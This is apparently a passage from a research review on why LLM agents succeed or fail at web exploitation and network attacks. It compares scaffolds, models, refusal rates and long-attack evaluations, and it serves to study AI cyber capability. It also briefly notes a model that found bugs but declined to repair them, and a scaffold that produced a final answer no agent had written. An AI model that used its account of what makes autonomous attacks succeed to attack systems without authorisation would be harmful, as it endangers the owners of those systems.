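David and Gervais's system solved ten more challenges than Codex did in a pass, and it cost $0.21 per challenge compared with Codex's $0.27. Simply comparing the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the difference, though comparing results challenge by challenge would be more sensitive. The lower cost suggests that the design reduces wasted effort.

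PentestGPT v2's advantage is probably smaller than the table shows. The 85% is its best result from three trials, and Deng and colleagues report a mean of 83%. With the mean, the residual falls to about three points. On Dhakal and colleagues' own scale, systems up to five points apart are practically comparable.

This seems to conflict with the component test of PentestGPT v2, where the added components together raised the score from 54% to 85%. The results differ because the 54% came from a basic agent with a command line, whereas Codex, with the same model and also a command line, solved about 80%. Most of the 31-point gain may therefore come from rebuilding what a well-made coding agent already provides, such as reliable tool use and sensible handling of long outputs.

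The two experiments aren't identical. Their reasoning settings and budgets may differ, and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the challenges before they would run. They also compared their results with the specialised systems' published scores instead of rerunning those systems. Still, the 26-point gap between two agents that both count as plain is large, and it shows how much a claim about a scaffold can depend on which agent it is compared with.

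These results apply to short tasks. On the GOAD network, Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2 compromised four of five machines, while the basic agent compromised two. Nobody has published a Codex result on GOAD. Specialised memory and planning may help more when an attack takes ten steps than when it takes two.

### Newer models in the same scaffold

Changing the model while keeping the scaffold has usually brought larger gains. With the simplest scaffold in the study by Bouchari and colleagues, the number of challenges solved at least once in three runs rose from nine with GPT-4.1 to 19 with GPT-5. The average GPT-5 run took about twice as long but used fewer steps and cost 37% less, so higher spending doesn't explain the improvement.

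Dhakal and colleagues found the same pattern with Codex.

| Model | Limit per challenge | First pass | Second pass | Average | Solved in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 |

The spending limit rose with each model, so the table combines the effects of changing the model and raising the budget. To separate them, Dhakal and colleagues counted only the GPT-5.5 solutions that cost no more than $0.75, which left 89 challenges. It isn't clear whether this count covers one pass or both together, but GPT-5 solved fewer either way (70 in one pass, 81 in both). GPT-5.5 also used 44% fewer tokens than GPT-5 over the two passes. The larger budget can therefore account for only a small part of the improvement.

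A newer model may score higher without reasoning better. It may have learned more about tools, learned to follow instructions more reliably or memorised discussions of these particular challenges. The random flags stop it from repeating a memorised answer, but it could still use memorised information about how a public challenge works.

Deng and colleagues claim that the choice of scaffold matters less as models improve. The five existing systems they tested scored between 27% and 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. They report that the relative spread fell from 44% to 22.5%. In percentage points, the gap narrowed only from 12 to 9, and the relative figure fell partly because all the scores rose.

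The gap also didn't keep narrowing. Four of these systems, including the best and worst from both earlier rounds, later ran with GPT-5.2 in extended reasoning mode and scored from 50% to 61%, a gap of 11 points. It is more accurate to say that the gap stayed at around ten points while every system improved.

The benefit of a newer model also varied by scaffold. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised PentestGPT's score by 15 points but VulnBot's by only 6, and PentestAgent overtook VulnBot for first place. VulnBot's fixed division of roles may have made up for weaknesses in GPT-4o that GPT-5 lacks. If so, a single number for the effect of the model or the scaffold would be misleading.

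### Whether 19 of 30 is a ceiling

Bouchari and colleagues tested their three scaffolds with GPT-5, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. Each setup solved 19 of 30 challenges, and all failed in the same vulnerability classes. The researchers infer that the agents had reached a ceiling regardless of scaffold or model, and that this suggests "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security".

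Their own data weaken part of this claim. GPT-4.1 solved only nine challenges in the same scaffold, so the score clearly depends on the model, and the only two models that both solved 19 are similar in strength. Deng and colleagues report 91% on the full set of 104 challenges, which is even harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 63%, although the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Three scaffolds | Claude Code | PentestGPT v2 | Codex |
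|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 30, chosen for variety | the same 30 | all 104 | all 104 |
| Model | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | GPT-5.5 |
| Tools | command line and Python | command line and file editing | 38 security tools | command line on a security-testing system |
| Attempts | three | one | three | two |
| Best score | 63% | 63% | 91% | 92% in one pass |

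The choice of challenges could explain some of the difference. With GPT-5, Codex solved 81 of the 104 in two passes, so it should solve about 23 in a random sample of 30, four more than the agents in the smaller study solved. The smaller study's sample wasn't random, because Bouchari and colleagues wanted to cover many classes of flaw. It has a larger share of business-logic challenges than the full set but a smaller share that involve cross-site scripting, so it isn't harder in every respect.

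The sample can't explain the whole difference, however. In its best trial, PentestGPT v2 left nine challenges unsolved. Even if all nine had been among the 30, it would have solved the other 21. This narrow margin disappears in an average trial, where the system left 11 or 12 unsolved. Codex with GPT-5.5 provides a firmer bound. It failed on eight challenges in each pass, so it solved at least 22 of the 30 each time. It failed on only five challenges in both passes, so it solved at least 25 of the 30 at least once.

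The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap either. The three scaffolds also had three tries at each challenge, and PentestGPT v2 averaged 89% per trial. The step limit may have mattered for Claude Code, which took 45.5 steps on average. If the study's 50-step limit applied to it, its successful runs averaged at least 43 steps, so some of its failed runs might have succeeded with more steps. The limit is less likely to explain the failures of the agent with a planner, which typically gave up at about 40 steps, before reaching the limit.

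That leaves the tools, the scaffold and the model. Claude Code solved 63% and PentestGPT v2 solved 91%, both using Claude Opus 4.5, so the model's abilities alone didn't set the limit. Extended reasoning accounts for some of the higher score, but PentestGPT v2 still solved 81% without it. The four older systems solved only 51% to 60% with the same model in extended reasoning mode. Codex reached a similar level to PentestGPT v2 with a newer model and no specialised scaffold.

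The result of 19 out of 30 is therefore best read as specific to the agents and setup tested. The later scores don't show that the weaknesses have gone, because Deng and colleagues designed their system after studying failures on the same benchmark, and GPT-5.5 may have encountered discussions of the benchmark's challenges. PentestGPT v2 also still failed on some blind injections, a class that the agents in the smaller study had failed on.

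Researchers could settle the question about the sample without running another agent, because Dhakal and colleagues have published the outcome of all 1,456 of their attempts. Anyone who knows which 30 challenges are in the smaller study could compare the agents on the same tasks.

### Refusals

An agent may also fail because the model refuses to attack. A grader that checks only for a flag records this as an ordinary failure, although a refusal is not evidence of how capable the model is.

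In HackWorld, both Claude 4 models solved fewer challenges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that planning matters more than capacity, but stricter safeguards in the newer models could have produced the same ranking.

This alternative has some support, because in many runs the Claude 4 models used none of the installed security tools, even though their instructions required them to.

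| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and text outline | Marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 44% | 39% | 19% |

The percentages show the share of runs that used at least one security tool. A run may use none because the model refuses, works in the browser instead, or gets stuck on its first page.

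Other evidence makes refusals an unlikely explanation for Claude 4 Sonnet's failures. Across the three formats, it solved nothing in 108 runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 11. If the two were equally able, Claude 4 Sonnet would have had to refuse nearly every challenge it could solve. The notes on its failures mostly describe repetitive activity and none describes a refusal, nor do Ren and colleagues have a category for refusals. Their labels are inconsistent enough that a few refusals could have been labeled as loops, but near-total refusal would be hard to miss.

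Deng and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in five systems on XBOW, and it solved 37% to 46% of the challenges. A general refusal to attack web applications therefore can't explain its score of zero on HackWorld. The cause could be the screen-based interface, harder challenges or safeguards specific to computer use, but the published results don't separate these explanations.

Whether an agent agrees to a task can depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In the live network test by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code refused the task, but their own system operated on the same network, using Claude Sonnet 4 for much of the detailed work. Comparing the two scaffolds therefore partly measures how each presents the request.

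Researchers have handled refusals in different ways. Lin and colleagues identified refusals explicitly when listing the systems that found nothing. Yang and colleagues reported GPT-6 Astra's refusals but gave it no score. Bouchari and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the agent gave up, whatever the reason.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 challenges and solves 48 of the other 80. It scores 48% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they are excluded. A customer who wants to know what the product will do should look at the 48%, while a researcher studying the model's reasoning should look at the 60%. The 60% can still mislead if the model mainly refuses the harder or more realistic challenges, so researchers need to report which challenges it refused as well as how many.

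## Whether the same failures appear in ordinary tasks and newer models

Agents also often do poorly on harmless tasks of similar length, such as looking up information, changing bookings or repairing programs. They stop early, lose their place and ignore signs that something has gone wrong, as they do in web exploitation. Lack of security knowledge and reluctance to attack are therefore unlikely to be the only reasons they fail at exploitation.

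### Harmless tasks on ordinary websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and saving it as the home store. In one condition, agents received a correct plan drawn from experts' notes on each task and only had to carry it out. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, completed the whole plan in 38.5% of tasks and met the user's request in 36.4%. The plans averaged about three subgoals, so if the subgoals were independent and equally hard, the agent achieved each one about 73% of the time (0.73³ ≈ 0.39).

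With GPT-5 nano, 34.2% of actions left the page unchanged. Some of these may have been harmless, since hovering over a menu doesn't always change the page, but in 10.4% of failures the agent got stuck repeating the same action more than three times. When it went straight to an address instead of following links, 32% of the addresses didn't exist. Exploitation agents waste steps in a similar way when they guess at pages that might contain a flag.

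Early stopping is clearer in tasks that span several pages. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate thousands of questions from more than 50 public websites. One question asks what two pairs of football boots cost together and which pair is rated higher. People scored 85%, while two agents running on GPT-4o often scored below 30%.

In a sample of 100 failed tasks, the agents missed at least one required page in 90 and stopped early in 40, so at least 30 tasks involved both failures (90 + 40 − 100). In the early stops that Huang and colleagues describe, the agents answered after finding only part of the evidence, which they mistook for all of it. On exploitation benchmarks, the flag largely protects agents from this mistake.

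Older agents also gave up on tasks they could have done. In the original experiments on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, GPT-4 called 54.9% of feasible tasks impossible. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both old models.

Agents from 2025 still ended searches too soon. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 437 tasks in data analysis, search and online tool use. GPT-5 did best, with an average success rate of 46%. Insufficient exploration accounted for 22.8% of all failures and 35.2% of those in search tasks. Incorrect analysis accounted for another 24.0% of all failures.

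Xi and colleagues also tested how GPT-5 performed when it had less to find. On tasks with clues hidden among files, giving it the clues directly raised its success rate from 50% to 62%. On tasks that required finding a suitable tool, providing the tool raised the rate from 47% to 54%. Searching was an obstacle, but GPT-5 still failed about 40% to 45% of the time with this help.

### Losing track and breaking written rules

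Agents can lose track of where they are even in a small, familiar environment. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed attempts at tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, file management, customer records and medical records, and identified the first part of each task that went wrong. In the file tasks, agents sometimes mistook which folder they were in and then changed files in the wrong place. This mistake accounted for 23% of the file-task failures with GPT-4.1 and 10% with o3, a stronger OpenAI model.

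The drop from 23% to 10% is weak evidence of progress, because the first figure represents three failures out of 13 and the second probably represents one. Song and colleagues got a more useful result by changing the environment and keeping the model the same. When they had the file system report the new folder and its contents after every move, GPT-4.1's failures of this kind fell from three to one. These numbers are also tiny, but the comparison directly tests whether stating the current position helps.

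Song and colleagues also found that agents made mistakes in simple comparisons and calculations during a task, but did the same operations correctly when given only the relevant data. They attribute the mistakes to distraction by irrelevant text. They limited each task to 20,000 tokens, well below the roughly 51,000 at which GPT-4o's accuracy began to fall in the test by Deng and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, but agents can evidently be distracted before their context window is nearly full.

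Fixing one failure often exposed another. In the medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed ten times because it didn't retrieve all the relevant records. After Song and colleagues made the tools show how many records remained, those failures disappeared and the total fell from 11 to five. The five remaining failures were of kinds that hadn't occurred before, with four runs exceeding their limits and one breaking a rule. Deng and colleagues did not report new kinds of failure when they reduced planning failures on security tasks.

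### Which mistakes start a failure

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software repair, computer use and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time.

After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. One wrong step also made the next step about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. For example, an agent that errs 3% of the time after a correct step would err 33% to 42% of the time after a wrong one. Simple calculations about long chains assume that errors at each step are independent, which isn't true when errors cluster like this.

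Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error of reasoning or planning, so counting the most visible errors would often identify the wrong cause. People located the mistakes, but a language model classified each one as original or a consequence of an earlier one. Its agreement with a second model was moderate (0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

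Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and the feedback they received, not on the scaffold. Software-repair agents rarely noticed their mistakes but often recovered because they got detailed feedback from the environment. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but received less help and stayed stuck. Web exploitation is probably more like computer use, since an agent can seldom tell from a refused request or a missing page what it should have done.

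Agents also fail to act on evidence already available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it. That share would probably be lower if successful runs were included, because agents that act on such evidence are more likely to succeed.

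The same study shows how a scaffold can create a false success. In one of its two source collections, 45% of the hand-crafted failures ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written, so a reader who saw only that answer would blame the model's judgement.

Language models are poor at finding where a run went wrong, so failure counts that rely on them are less reliable. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The best located the first mistake in 26.8% of software-repair runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model, trained on the human labels, did better. Using it to choose the best of an agent's several runs raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method could help testers whose task has no flag, though Rahman and colleagues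 did not test it on web exploitation.

### Whether execution or recognition is the bottleneck

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck on ordinary websites, while Bouchari and colleagues say that recognition is the main bottleneck in web exploitation. Their figures look very different.

| | Ordinary web tasks | Web exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Aghzal and colleagues | Bouchari and colleagues |
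| Model | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 |
| Usual actions | clicking, typing and opening pages | commands and Python programs |
| Success with a correct plan or flaw | 36% | 83% |

Part of the difference is how much of the plan an agent has to work out. A request on an ordinary website contains most of the plan. When agents wrote their own plans in plain language, they omitted only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans and more often erred by adding unnecessary detail. In a web challenge, the agent is told to find a flag but not which flaw to exploit, so it has to discover the central part of the plan before it can execute anything.

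The action format also affects how execution fails, and an agent can choose valid actions without knowing what to do. When GPT-5 nano had to name both an action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid. When it chose from a numbered list, only 2% were invalid, but it often chose arbitrarily when unsure. With a broader set of actions, 3% were invalid, and an agent that got stuck often turned to a search engine or guessed an address.

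Exploitation agents that use a command line don't have to find the right button on a page. That may be one reason Claude 4 Sonnet did so much better in text-based systems than in HackWorld.

Model size probably matters as well. With the same human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 met the user's request in 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. If success varies this much among three inexpensive models, a full-size GPT-5 might do far better than any of them. The study didn't test full-size GPT-5, so its results can't establish that execution is the bottleneck for stronger models.

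The findings of Rahman and colleagues only partly resolve the conflict. Invalid actions may often be symptoms of bad planning, but the agents in the ordinary-web study failed even with a correct plan. A correct plan still leaves many small decisions to the agent, and choosing the wrong link after misreading a page could count as an execution error in one study and a reasoning error in the other. Aghzal and colleagues also found that letting agents replan once, after they had learned something about the site by trying, substantially improved success, even though the new plans matched the human ones less closely.

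Execution is also a serious obstacle when agents attack real web applications. Oke and colleagues' system failed to confirm an exploit in 15 of 25 applications, even when they told it the type and location of the flaw. Recognizing the flaw may therefore be the main difficulty in short, artificial challenges because exploiting it there is comparatively easy.

### Longer attacks by newer models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

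By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If every step were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish in 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% to finish in 60%. Cutting the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would then double the completion rate.

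The difference between three and six successes could be due to chance, since each version made only ten attempts (p ≈ 0.37). But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Together, these results strongly suggest that language models can complete a long chain of dependent steps.

These results don't show which web failures have disappeared. The model starts with access to the network it is attacking, so it doesn't have to break in through a website. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Better memory, broader knowledge or greater persistence could each explain the progress.

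Newer models seem to make better use of a large budget. In AISI's tests, they kept completing more steps as the limit rose to 100 million tokens, and they gained disproportionately from higher limits. Older agents in the experiment by Ren and colleagues gained little or nothing from extra steps. The two tests differ in almost every other respect, but a model that can use more time productively should be less likely to loop or stop early.

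AISI also has a set of shorter security challenges, some of which involve web exploitation. The six longest would each take experts an estimated eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI doesn't report the web challenges separately, so the results can't show whether blind injection, for example, has become easy.

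Results are less favourable on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. Six leading systems completed some of the attacks, including ones that required them to gain access and then move further into a network. But they often missed hidden parts of the target, performed inconsistently from run to run and failed to complete chains of steps after breaking in.

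These results suggest that progress has been uneven. Models now exploit familiar flaws in short challenges very reliably, as GPT-5.5 did in Codex, but they still miss hidden entry points and, on real applications, business-logic flaws that depend on the owner's rules. No published experiment has tested successive models on the same real web applications and classified their failures in the same way, so we can't tell how quickly each type of failure is becoming less common.

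### Traces from models released in mid-2026

The most comparable trace analyses of newer models come from harmless tasks. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on games that contain both bugs disclosed in the task and bugs the agent must find. The researchers compared the agents' visible plans, actions and code changes, and found that the main weakness differed between most models.

| Model | Main weakness |
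|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | none dominant; it usually found problems by itself |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | found additional bugs but sometimes declined to repair them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | often stopped after covering the disclosed bugs |
| Kimi K3 | missed hidden bugs and checked its own work unreliably |

GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of not looking beyond what the prompt specifies resembles that of the agent in the Wiz investigation, which spent an hour on the directories it had been given and never looked for others. The habit probably comes more from the model than from its scaffold, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly in Codex (29.1) and Claude Code (26.7). Claude Opus 5 shows that language models can look further. But it may not search as widely in a web attack, since a tester's instructions also limit what the agent is allowed to touch.

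Newer models are still unreliable on ordinary work that changes stored records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Its average success rate on the remaining tasks was therefore about 36%.

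Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Most of its failures were on tasks it solved in other attempts. In the study of web challenges by Bouchari and colleagues, by contrast, most failed runs were on challenges the agent never solved. The number of attempts explains some of this difference, since Qwen3.8-27B had twenty chances to solve each task and the web agent had three.

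Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. Neither the agent's reply nor its tool calls showed that anything was wrong, so Li and colleagues could detect the failures only by comparing the final records with what the task required.

### Four possible explanations

Agents may fail because they track state poorly, can't judge difficulty, match patterns without understanding what an application's owner intended, or were trained in ways that reward short tasks. These explanations can all be partly true, but each leads to a different prediction.

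| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state-keeping | Stating the current situation explicitly should help, especially in long tasks | Direct tests show improvement, but mostly in small samples |
| No sense of difficulty | Difficulty estimates should improve decisions to switch or stop | One system improved modestly |
| Pattern matching without a model of intent | Agents should do better when they receive the owner's rules | Indirect and mixed |
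| Training that rewards short tasks | Practice on longer tasks should reduce early stopping | No direct test |

Weak state-keeping has the best experimental support. Stating the current folder reduced errors in the file tasks, and adding a memory store improved PentestGPT v2 on all three security benchmarks. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on grid puzzles. It found conflicting judgements about the state in 85.0% of failures, and poor planning or execution ability in only 8.4%.

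The 85% figure probably overstates the problem for a single agent. In these puzzles, a planner sets subgoals for a separate actor, and their accounts of the situation can conflict, which can't happen when one agent works alone. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the failures even though it was one of the models in the experiment. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, which would have been very unlikely if models were generally unable to keep track of state.

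Misjudging difficulty could explain why some agents persist on a hopeless path and others stop too soon. Difficulty estimates modestly improved PentestGPT v2's results, which supports this explanation but leaves most failures unexplained. It fits the early stops on ordinary websites less well, because many of those agents treated an incomplete answer as complete. A researcher could test this by telling the agent how many pages the answer requires. If the agent then kept looking, better criteria for finishing would help more than better difficulty estimates.

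If the explanation based on intent is right, written rules should help. Agents did find more business-logic flaws once they knew the software's name. But the airline agents studied by Song and colleagues already had written rules, and breaking them still accounted for half of o3's failures. The models applied the same rules correctly when they saw them without the surrounding text. Adding rule checks and reminders to the tools did not reduce GPT-4.1's three rule violations in the airline tasks.

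A missing specification may therefore explain why agents overlook a business-logic flaw, but supplying one wouldn't guarantee that they use it. In a long web attack, an agent would have to remember the specified rule while dealing with logins, error pages and the results of earlier tests, so the third explanation would depend partly on the first.

The weakest evidence is for the idea that a model trained mainly on short tasks learns to finish quickly and carries that habit into work that needs more patience. Xi and colleagues compared two models given extra training as agents with the original models. The smaller one's success rate rose from 6.6% to 15.7%, and the larger one's from 21.7% to 32.2%. These gains are large, but the training could have improved tool use as well as persistence, and the comparison didn't vary the length of the training tasks.

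Training can't be the only influence on when an agent stops, because Codex persisted much longer on failed web challenges than two other coding agents did when all three used GPT-5. To test the effect of task length in training, researchers could train two copies of one model for the same amount of time, one on short tasks and the other on long ones, and then run both in the same scaffold. If the copy trained on long tasks stopped early less often without knowing more about security, the length of its training tasks would be the likely reason.
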